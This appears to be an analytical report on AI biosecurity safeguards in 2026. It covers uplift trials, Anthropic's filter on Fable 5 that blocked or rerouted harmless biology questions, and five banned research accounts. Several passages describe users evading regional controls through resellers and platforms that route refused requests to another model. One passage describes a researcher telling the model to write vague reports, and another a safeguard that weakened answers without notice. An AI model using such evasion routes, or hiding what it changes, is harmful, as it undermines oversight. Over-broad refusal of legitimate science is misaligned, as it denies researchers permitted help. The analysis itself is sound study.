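Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could find the right answer, while Hong and colleagues measured whether they could complete laboratory tasks, which require more than a correct answer. In a made-up example, models raise a novice's chance of producing a sound plan from 30% to 60%, and 20% of people with a sound plan can carry it out. The success rate then rises from 6% to 12%. In a group of 77, about nine people would succeed instead of five, a difference that a trial of this size would usually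 fail to detect.

The novices also needed different skills to use the models in the laboratory than on test questions. An expert who already knows what matters writes the test questions in technical language. In the laboratory, a novice whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, describe it and judge whether the model's reply makes sense. Results on tasks involving DNA fragments, for example, differed sharply. Zhang and colleagues saw their largest gain on a coding task about fragments, where models raised the average score from 16.7% to 77.8%, but these participants could program. In the laboratory trial, many people with models made mistakes when choosing fragments.

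Both studies found that novices got less from the models than the models could provide. In the computer study, models working alone usually outscored novices who used them. In the laboratory study, people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, and 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine. More practice with models might raise the gains in both settings.

Neither study measures the risk of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold gain in a repeat of the laboratory trial would correspond to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is a considered guess, but it shows that they did not expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory success.

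### Known weapons, novel weapons and Mythos 5

Both studies used models that developers had since replaced, so decisions about newer models were based on the developers' own assessments. In 2026, Anthropic used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, which is close to the company's 2025 threshold, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

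In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2, calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

These statements are compatible, though barely, because a model can save a skilled team months of work without replacing the one specialist the team lacks. The distinction is harder to maintain under the longer definition of CB-2 in *CB Threat Models*, a set of unofficial notes on the system card for the earlier Mythos Preview. By that definition, a model reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources to make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic had conceded that its model could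 help significantly, so its conclusion depended on how destructive the resulting weapon could be, which is very hard to test.

According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic also found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons. Treating the model as CB-1 was therefore partly a precaution, as activating ASL-3 had been a year earlier. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about the later Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty, and kept the same biological safeguards on that model's public version.

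### How developers test for expert uplift

Developers test for this kind of help with expert red-teaming, automated tests and tabletop exercises. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge what it produces. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic gave experts with doctorates access to Mythos and Opus models. These experts worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than experts who had only the internet. Yet every protocol contained critical errors that would have made the experiment fail.

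Anthropic also asked biologists to plan a catastrophic biological agent with Mythos. Evaluators found flaws in even the best plans, and one noted that the model had suggested steps that would guarantee failure. When an expert proposed an unworkable idea, the model often developed it enthusiastically instead of suggesting an alternative.

These tests preceded Mythos 5, and they don't show whether a real team would have found and corrected the errors. Experienced scientists expect a first protocol to fail, and a well-funded team can spend months repairing it. The evaluators also judged the plans on paper, so they could have missed a fatal flaw or dismissed an unusual idea that would have worked.

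In an automated test, the model answers questions or completes a design task, and software scores the result. Developers can repeat such tests cheaply on every new model. But the software needs a known answer or a reliable way to score a design, and nobody has either for a weapon that doesn't yet exist. High scores also don't show that a person could use the answers, as the gap between the two novice studies suggests.

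MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind Anthropic's CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1 and pointed out that the company depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of was an RNA sequence design task that Anthropic had introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May. Tests with people are slower to run and harder to repeat, so small differences between successive models may reflect who took part.

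In a tabletop exercise, a team works through a project on paper. Organisers can compare how quickly teams with and without a model produce a plan, and how good the plans are. This is useful for studying coordination and choice of method, but it leaves out practical setbacks such as dying cells and missing deliveries. A team may therefore lose in the laboratory the months it saved on paper.

The most direct evidence about CB-2 would come from building a weapon, which nobody should do. Even making components of one to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Hindustan Times. A Microsoft team designed 76,000 modified DNA sequences to test the checks at DNA suppliers, but did not make any of them after a warning that others might interpret doing so as pursuing a weapon.

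### Why the target moved towards skilled users

Anthropic designed its 2025 filters to stop non-experts. But when it launched Fable 5, it said it used classifiers because the "research biology capabilities" of its Mythos-class models created a substantial risk of helping malicious actors. In an August statement quoted by the Hindustan Times, the company added that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

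A model's mistakes protect the public less when the user is skilled, because an expert can often spot bad advice that a novice would follow. As an invented example, suppose a project has ten steps and a model gives correct advice on each one 80% of the time. A novice who follows all of it has about an 11% chance of getting ten correct steps. An expert who catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes has about an 82% chance. The expert could have done some of the work without the model, but an unreliable model can still be valuable to an expert even when it is nearly useless to a novice.

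A filter has to recognise different questions from skilled people than from novices. A novice probably has to name a dangerous agent and ask how to make and spread it, which reveals the purpose. A skilled person can leave out the purpose and ask only about the step they are stuck on, such as a disappointing yield or a confusing sequencing result, and a vaccine developer asks the same things. A classifier trained to detect weapons content would correctly give such questions a low score, so lowering its threshold would be a poor remedy. To block them, the AI developer has to rewrite the rules to restrict research biology itself.

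Extending the filter from weapons content to advanced research affects far more honest users. If 1,000 of every million biology conversations contain weapons content and 200,000 concern advanced research (again, invented figures), the extended filter covers about 200 times as many conversations, almost all of them legitimate. Anthropic nevertheless restricted nearly all biology when it launched Fable 5.

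There are reasons to doubt that the risk from experts should determine how broad a filter is for everyone. A well-resourced group is best able to get around a filter by paying for jailbreaks, stealing a vetted user's account or hiring the specialist it lacks. Novices are far more numerous, and OpenAI still treats them as its main concern at its High level. Joe Torres, a senior author of the laboratory trial, told the Hindustan Times that the trial's findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. But he also said the field lacks good data on whether AI most helps experienced laboratory workers or people skilled at using models.

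### The missing trial of 2026 models

Critics of broad filters can reply that no trial has measured how much 2026 models help people in a real laboratory, and as of early November 2026 that still appears to be true. Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in the year, but no results seem to be public. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on 6 November, introduces 100 tasks that test how AI agents interpret raw laboratory data. It does not measure whether people achieve more with the agents' help.

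The reply is a good answer to anyone who claims to know how much uplift these models provide, but it's a weaker reason to release them without filters, because trials take so long. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems and helped with the laboratory trial, reported that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. In the six months before the results appeared, developers released four leading models with better biological capabilities. A developer that waited for a trial of each model would usually get the results after it had already replaced the model.

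GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, another version of METR's account of the trial, recommends running such trials every six months. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they urgently need them. It warns that nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects outside the study, and calls for pilot studies of expert uplift, which will be much harder to design.

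Expert uplift is the main reason for extending a filter into research biology, but the public evidence for it is the weakest. Anthropic therefore based the Fable 5 filter largely on its judgement of its own tests. That may have been enough to justify caution at launch, but it gave the company little basis for estimating how much risk it removed by blocking any particular kind of research.

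## Biology blocked almost entirely, then partly reopened (June to August 2026)

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a filter that covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had covered what the company calls a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. According to the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company widened the coverage because it worried that well-resourced attackers would seek help with risky research and because its models had become better at practical scientific work.

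Its main public example involved adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. Anthropic asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. Although Anthropic had not trained its Mythos-class models, the tier that includes Fable 5, for this task, they did better than specialised protein models. Anthropic argued that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. That is a fair reason for concern, but the test is only indirect evidence about weapons, because a virus needs much more than a well-assembled shell to spread or kill.

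### Fallback compared with refusal

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers it. At launch that model was Claude Opus 4.8. By August, Anthropic was sending flagged biology requests to the newer Claude Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. The arrangement makes sense only if the substitute is less dangerous than Fable 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much. Opus 5 also has its own classifiers, which may block the request a second time.

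In Anthropic's apps the switch is automatic. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1*, the user sees a notice that the model has changed and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The classifiers check everything Fable reads, including earlier messages, files, search results and stored memory, so a question about a virus can trigger another fallback after the user has switched back and moved on to something else. Anthropic suggests editing the original message.

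If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can then reword the request or send it to a weaker model themselves. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API get a refusal for flagged requests unless they have set up a fallback.

| | Fallback (default in the apps) | Refusal (default in the API) |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer** | Opus answers in the same conversation | None |
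| **What the user sees** | A notice and a label naming the model | A code giving the reason the response stopped |
| **What happens next** | The conversation stays on Opus | The developer's program has to handle the refusal |
| **Main loss** | Fable's extra ability | The answer, and possibly the rest of an automated task |

The API returns refusals with status code 200, which normally means success. A program that checks only for error codes could treat a refusal as a finished answer.

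The testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that accuracy was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when Vals counted every refusal as a failure, which lowered the model's rank from second to 94th. For someone who only wants correct answers to exam questions, the fallback to Opus 4.8 recovers nearly all the lost accuracy.

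The safeguards probably reduce performance more on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those on which its safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the loss, but a weaker model taking over partway through would lower the pass rate.

A fallback also leaves the user better informed than a hidden restriction would. Fortune (2026) contrasted the biology fallback, which was disclosed to users, with another of Fable's launch safeguards, which weakened answers about advanced AI development without notice. The biology fallback was easier to miss in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. Outside testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

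### Whether the alternative was a delay

Anthropic said in August that starting with a very broad filter had let it release the model while it worked on a narrower filter. Holding the model back until the narrower filter was ready would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The dates support this, since the narrower filter arrived a little over eight weeks after the launch, although a government order kept the model offline for nearly three of them. Most programmers and lawyers would have gained nothing from the wait. The broad filter left biologists little worse off than a delay would have, since they could still use Opus 4.8 as before.

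Anthropic had options other than delay. It could have launched Fable 5 with the older, narrower biology filter, but rejected this based on its own risk assessment. It could also have had an access programme for biologists ready on the first day. Instead, it said that some researchers and companies would be able to join one "in the coming weeks". The choice between a broad filter and a delay therefore depends on a risk assessment that outsiders can only partly check, and on how the company had scheduled its work.

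The launch post estimated that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. (Silicon Canals misquotes this as more than 95%, which is the share of sessions with no fallback.) The estimate covers all users and all classifiers, including those for cybersecurity and for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Like the earlier averages over all traffic, it could be low even if a filter interrupted every biology session, as long as such sessions were rare.

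Counting sessions also doesn't show how much each user loses. A session with one flag counts the same as a session with twenty, and because the conversation stays on Opus after a fallback, a single flag near the start can leave the user without Fable's help for hours.

### What the filter caught

Reporters quickly found harmless questions that triggered the classifier. Silicon Canals describes tests by The Verge and Business Insider in which "What are mitochondria" and questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer were rerouted to Opus 4.8.

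The complaints resumed when Anthropic restored the model on 1 July. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected several, including one from the physician Derya Unutmaz, who had asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. The article calls these cases refusals, but at least one user who asked about mitochondria got a basic answer, with a notice that the safeguards were intentionally broad and might flag safe, routine work.

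The interruptions affected the work of people whose jobs involve biology. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes trying to use Fable to rewrite salmon, his widely used program for analysing RNA sequencing data, in a different programming language. He had already converted several of his laboratory's other programs, mostly with Opus models. Fable immediately flagged his detailed instructions and offered to pass them to Opus 4.8. He was asking for programming help, but describing salmon requires a good deal of genomics.

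The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed a bug report about the same problem. The classifier was firing on essentially the first turn of new Claude Code sessions, probably because it was reading project files or stored memory along with his message, and a disease modeller's files contain a lot of material about epidemics.

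A small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, examined the launch filter more systematically. It gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 120 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
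| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Fable blocked 36% of the harmless questions in the test, but that figure depends on which subjects the test included. In the four affected subjects, it blocked 43 of 60 questions, or 72%.

The test's results suggest that the filter blocked most biology at every level, as Anthropic had said it would. Many of the blocks that users took for malfunctions were therefore part of the launch design. The results are weaker evidence for a difference the write-up emphasizes, that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology. With only 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal.

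### The biologists' objections

An anonymous biologist made a much broader criticism in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published while the model was offline. The biologist complained that the launch filter blocked undergraduate coursework and questions about people's own health, and thought that a record of interest in biology might be enough to trigger it on every request. Famulare's experience makes that last suggestion plausible. Anthropic has largely accepted the complaint about coursework and health. It warned at launch that the filter was stricter than ideal, and in August it tried to unblock these kinds of questions.

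The biologist was more worried about the effect on research. If Anthropic kept making strong claims about biological risk, governments might require every new model to carry similar restrictions and might regulate existing biotechnology harshly. Both would slow the search for new treatments. The fear had some basis, because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called for governments to have the power to block models that present unacceptable risks.

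Anthropic agrees that a great deal is at stake for medicine. It reported that its protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards, and that nine of 14 protein targets had yielded strong drug candidates. These are a seller's claims about its product, but if they are right, the broad filter denied scientists a lot of useful help. Anthropic's response is to give vetted researchers access, which helps those it admits but does not address the concern about regulation.

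The biologist also thought that Anthropic had not provided enough evidence. Any technology can be used for harm, so anyone who wants to restrict one should have to show that its balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad. Anthropic cites its own capability assessments, which it says show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. It also cites the 2026 threat assessment, in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The threat assessment supports the claim that capable attackers exist, but it can't establish that Fable 5 would help them much.

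The biologist has a good case that the public evidence was thin, but that doesn't mean Anthropic should have released the model without the filter. Blocking biology unnecessarily for two months delays some research and annoys many people, but a catastrophic release would do far more harm and couldn't be undone. This argument is stronger for a temporary filter than for a permanent one, because the harm to research grows over time and the company has longer to produce evidence.

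The biologist's last argument was that Anthropic misunderstands what limits progress in biology. Amodei had suggested that AI simulation might soon replace some of the slow, expensive experiments in drug development. The biologist replied that researchers learn about living systems by slowly sampling them, and that no amount of reasoning can replace this. If that is right, the same limit should slow anyone making a weapon, which is consistent with the small gains in the laboratory trial of novices.

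Anthropic's virus-shell result partly counters this argument, because the models predicted an experimental outcome by reasoning alone. Also, a drug developer must run long clinical trials to show that a treatment is safe and effective in people, while an attacker can skip them. Slow experiments probably still protect the public, but less than the difficulty of developing drugs suggests.

### The update of August 2026

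Anthropic put a new biology classifier into service on its own platforms on 6 August and announced it the next day. The outside cloud services that sell access to Fable were to follow. The work had taken several weeks:

1. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution and described the permitted uses of biology in much more detail.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
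3. Anthropic produced new training data from the revised rules.
4. It retrained the classifier on these data.
5. It verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content while allowing more harmless requests.

After the update, Fable 5 could answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, still went to Opus 5. The company acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

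Complaints that the model refused simple questions also continued after Anthropic loosened the safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one observer's joke that the model still would not explain how babies are made.

Anthropic explained the remaining errors with a diagram that divides biology content into four bands: clearly harmful, dual-use, very probably harmless, and clearly harmless. The "very probably harmless" band is the safety margin, where the classifier blocks requests even though Anthropic thinks they carry very little risk.

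A margin is useful because a classifier's scores are imprecise. If the filter blocked only requests that looked clearly dual-use, a dangerous request that scored slightly too low would get through. Blocking some harmless content near the boundary catches more of these requests and forces attackers to disguise theirs more thoroughly. But it also blocks people whose ordinary questions resemble dual-use ones. At launch, the margin was wide enough to include questions about mitochondria.

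The diagram shows the August update as a narrower margin. Anthropic also says that the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Narrowing the margin alone makes it easier for a disguised request to get past the classifier, whereas a more accurate classifier can block fewer harmless requests without missing additional dangerous ones. The update seems to have combined the two changes, but the announcement gives no measurements that would separate their effects.

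### What the 85% figure measures

In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products, but from a very high level. If the launch filter blocked 95% of biology requests (an invented figure), an 85% cut would leave it blocking about 14%, or one in seven. That is a large improvement, but anyone who uses the model for biology every day would still be blocked often.

The improvement was also uneven. Suppose a test contains 900 everyday biology requests and 100 dual-use ones, and the launch filter blocked all 1,000. If the new filter blocks 50 of the everyday requests and all 100 dual-use ones, fallbacks fall from 1,000 to 150, a reduction of 85%. A student asking everyday questions would now get a fallback about 6% of the time, but a virologist asking dual-use questions would still get one every time.

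Anthropic described the figure differently in *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September launch post for the next model, which says that the biology safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. In the invented example, that number would be 94%, because it leaves out the 100 dual-use requests. Both descriptions can be accurate if nearly all the fallbacks at launch came from elementary questions, or if the dual-use fallbacks fell by a similar proportion. Anthropic may simply have described one measurement in two ways. The September wording is the safer guide for researchers because it doesn't cover research questions.

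Neither description covers the harmful requests that now get through. Malicious requests are so rare that the number of fallbacks would hardly change if the new classifier missed every one. Anthropic checked that the classifier still "generally" triggers, but the announcement gives no false-negative rate for either the old filter or the new one, so outsiders can't tell whether the 85% cut weakened the protection. Anthropic could probably publish such a rate without helping attackers much, since in 2025 it reported the share of known attacks that its first production classifiers blocked.

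Even if the test was accurate, the number of fallbacks in daily use could also have fallen by less than 85%. People who had stopped asking Fable about biology may have started again after the announcement, and some of their questions would have triggered fallbacks.

### Later changes

Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, kept the August safeguards for biology, so Anthropic still sent biology research questions to an Opus model. Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep narrowing its filters. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions.

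The September launch post also shows that a scientist might have gained little by choosing Fable 5, the restricted model, over its fallback, Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5 scored 24.7% with its safeguards on and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. The difference is within the margin of error, so the two may have been equally good. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, also with safeguards on, which suggests that the safeguards still allow a good deal of scientific work. However, the test covers more than biology, and Anthropic says the safeguards probably lowered both Fable models' scores.

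By September, Anthropic was charging for requests that its biology classifier blocked before Fable had written anything, but not for requests that its cybersecurity classifier blocked at the same stage. Anthropic says that the charge disrupts coordinated attacks, and that its false-positive rates are lowest in the categories where the charge applies. But Anthropic doesn't count blocked virologists as false positives, so the rate could be low even if many legitimate scientists are charged for requests that Fable never answered. If Opus then answers the request, the user pays for that separately.

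Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's early testing found about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1. If this test is comparable with August's, biology blocks had fallen to about 9% of their launch level (15% × 60%). The filter still stopped most biology research and sent it to Opus 5. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

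Anthropic also judged that the underlying model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons. The blogger Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but wanted to know what test result would have changed the decision. Biologists could ask the same about the filter, because Anthropic has not said what result would persuade it to open research biology to all users.

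## Five cases of scientists cut off (September 2026)

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026), Anthropic described five cases in which it had banned accounts used for biological research that it believed could have supported weapons development. The company said that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published such evidence from its own platform. Everything known about the cases comes from Anthropic.

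All five involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. They therefore reveal little about the much broader filter on Fable 5.

### What Anthropic found

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Mosquitoes carry this virus, which can cause severe pain for months. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new or stronger properties. It can help with vaccines but can also make a pathogen more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

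The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application, but Anthropic investigated further because the combination of the subject and the institute worried it. Staff linked the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Many of the scientists were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform's developers had also arranged for another company's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse.

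Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks the platform relied on, and shared its findings with governments and the affected AI developers. The operator regained access within days. Claude later helped edit documents from the same chikungunya research, and Anthropic inferred from them that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. The company says it is still banning linked accounts as it finds them.

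Also in May, Anthropic discovered a researcher who was using Claude to study how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. About half of confirmed human infections with such viruses are fatal, but the viruses do not yet spread efficiently between people. Research on their adaptation could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early. It could also help someone create such a strain, or lead to a laboratory accident.

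This researcher seemed to have a credible institutional position and probably had access to virus samples, but used Claude from an unsupported region and concealed their identity. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about planning experiments, analysing data and writing up results. Classifiers blocked this kind of work on the stronger models, so all of it took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical and banned the account.

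Another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers and had links to accounts that Anthropic had already banned. One customer had used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application came from a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities and concerned orthopoxviruses, which include the smallpox and mpox viruses. The applicants proposed to identify genes that help the viruses evade the immune system and to confirm that removing one of them weakened the virus in mice. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the viruses' ability to evade the immune system. The classifier did not block the work, which Anthropic attributes partly to the application's explicit focus on weakening the virus.

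Opus 5 also handles the biology requests that Fable 5's filter diverts, so the users who sent them can evidently still get help with a lot of scientific work.

The remaining two cases involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to catalogue venom molecules from several groups of animals, then to build a system that generated and optimised new ones. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs. But the catalogue also included molecules that can cause paralysis, and the system could have produced harmful compounds related to toxins under export control. Anthropic learned from the conversations that the state supported the research. International assessments had raised concerns about work on this class of toxins in that country.

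The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme, mostly with therapeutic aims. The projects also included a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to be vague about which toxin and viral proteins the reports covered.

In May, Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases. Its classifier had hardly interfered with the work because the company had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, and the users were trained scientists working on new compounds.

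### How Anthropic reached its decisions

It was not clear from the conversations whether any of the research was meant for weapons. Volz reports in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company erred on the side of caution because missing a malicious project could have severe consequences. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for weapons, but that "a military institution doing gain-of-function research is concerning."

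Anthropic could justify the bans without resolving that question, because it says the users in all five cases had evaded its controls on unsupported regions, which breaks its rules whatever the research is for. In the two toxin cases, this is the only ground it gives. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* attributes the bans to the combination of sensitive research and concealment. Evading the regional controls was enough to close the accounts, but the combination probably explains why Anthropic investigated and why it chose to publish these cases.

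The five cases therefore give little indication of what Anthropic would do if a scientist in a supported country did the same toxin research openly and under their own name. The classifier on these models would have let most of the research through, and the regional rule would not apply, so Anthropic would have to decide whether the research itself justified a ban.

### What each signal is worth

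A signal is evidence of weapons work only if people doing it show the signal more often than other scientists do. By that standard, some signals in these cases are much weaker evidence than they seem.

Anyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to hide their location, so hiding it doesn't distinguish weapons researchers from other users there. The country itself is some evidence of weapons work. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told the New York Times that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. But Russia and China also have very large numbers of ordinary biologists.

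Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that scientists might hide their use of a model out of a desire for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme. They might also hide it, he said, because they want the best available tools for their research and careers. A second expert, who asked not to be named, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the help that American and European colleagues already get.

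Concealing the purpose of the work is better evidence than hiding a location, which a scientist can do while still describing their research honestly. But it has innocent explanations too. Filters that block legitimate biology give honest users a reason to reword their questions. The progress reports in the toxin case may have been vague to suit their intended readers, and scientists often keep unpublished targets to themselves.

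A military connection doesn't show that a project is offensive. Koblentz pointed out that the American military also does and sponsors research on infectious diseases that threaten its troops. The connection is stronger evidence when the research would make a virus more harmful than when it is routine work on a vaccine. State funding is weaker evidence than a military connection, because governments pay for a great deal of ordinary biology.

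An invented example shows how much two such signals together can raise the odds that a scientist works on weapons. Suppose one in 1,000 scientists using Claude from blocked countries for this kind of research works for a weapons programme. Suppose also that 60% of the weapons researchers conceal their purpose, compared with 15% of the others, and that 50% have military ties, compared with 10% of the others. Concealment then multiplies the odds by four, and military ties multiply them by five. If the two signals are independent, the chance that someone who shows both is a weapons researcher rises from 0.1% to about 2%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because military institutes often require secrecy even for innocent work.

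A 2% chance is far too low to support an accusation, for the same reason that a single classifier flag is weak evidence when misuse is rare. A 2% chance could still justify withholding a powerful model if the possible harm is great and the user can do without it.

Anthropic also gives a historical reason not to rely on a scientist's apparent sincerity. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. An honest scientist can therefore unknowingly contribute to a weapon. But this argument also makes suspicion very hard to dispel, because an innocent scientist and a deceived one would both give a convincing account of peaceful aims.

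### Responses short of a ban, and beyond it

A developer that is unsure about a user has several options, which differ in how much they help and in how much harm they do if the suspicion is wrong.

| Response | Main effect | Use in the five cases |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or request for an explanation | Gives an honest user a chance to respond | Anthropic mentions none |
| Blocking a request | Withholds one answer | The classifier blocked the chikungunya application |
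| Restriction to older models | Limits the quality of the help | The classifiers had this effect in the bird flu case |
| Further investigation | Provides context that a single request lacks | Staff investigated after the chikungunya block |
| Account ban | Ends access until the user finds another route | Anthropic banned accounts in all five cases |
| Action against resellers' networks | Cuts off many users at once | Anthropic and its partners did this in the chikungunya case |
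| Sharing findings with other developers | Makes it harder to move to another model | Anthropic did this in the chikungunya case |
| Sharing findings with governments | Allows an official investigation | Anthropic did this in the chikungunya case |

Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, writes that Anthropic intentionally restricted suspicious accounts to older models. But Anthropic says the bird flu researcher ended up on weaker models because the classifiers blocked the work on stronger ones, not because staff imposed a penalty. A developer could impose this restriction as a penalty. A scientist would still get help with routine tasks while investigators gathered evidence, but a dangerous project would also keep getting some help in the meantime.

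Bans are imprecise when many people share an account, as the reseller's customers did. One customer's orthopoxvirus application can end access for a dozen others, though none of them had a right to use Claude through the reseller. Bans are also easy to get around, as the chikungunya platform's return within days shows. Sharing findings with other developers addresses part of that problem, because a ban by one company achieves little if users can get answers from a competitor's model. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not name the other model on the chikungunya platform or say whether users had got answers from it.

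A report to a government can harm an innocent scientist far more than losing access to Claude. But it may be the only response that can stop a real weapons programme, since governments can combine the company's evidence with their own intelligence.

Anthropic also used what it learned to adjust its safeguards, which could lead its filters to block more legitimate scientists in the same fields.

### Why Anthropic named nobody

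Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, along with some details of the biology. It described the users as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm. It said that identifying them or their laboratories could expose them to harm. An accusation of weapons work could end a career even if it later proved false, and Anthropic had not established that any such accusation was true.

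But anonymity prevents outsiders from checking the company's judgement. Koblentz would want to examine a researcher's publications and interests, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Nobody can do that for an unnamed scientist at an unnamed institution. Volz says that Weber and Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the report before its release, but that is not the same as examining the conversations and account records behind it. A panel of outside biologists could examine those in confidence, which would protect the scientists and still provide a check on Anthropic.

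Anthropic's account of the five cases mentions no notice to the users, no chance for them to explain their research and no appeal, though the company may have offered some of these without mentioning them. An appeal based on the science could hardly have succeeded in the two toxin cases, because the stated offence was using Claude from an unsupported region, which breaks the rules even if the research is peaceful. A scientist who made such an appeal would also have had to reveal the identity and location they had been hiding.

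A right to reply would matter more for findings that Anthropic passes to governments. A banned user notices that the account has stopped working, but may never learn that an intelligence agency has received a file about them.

### The dispute over the cases

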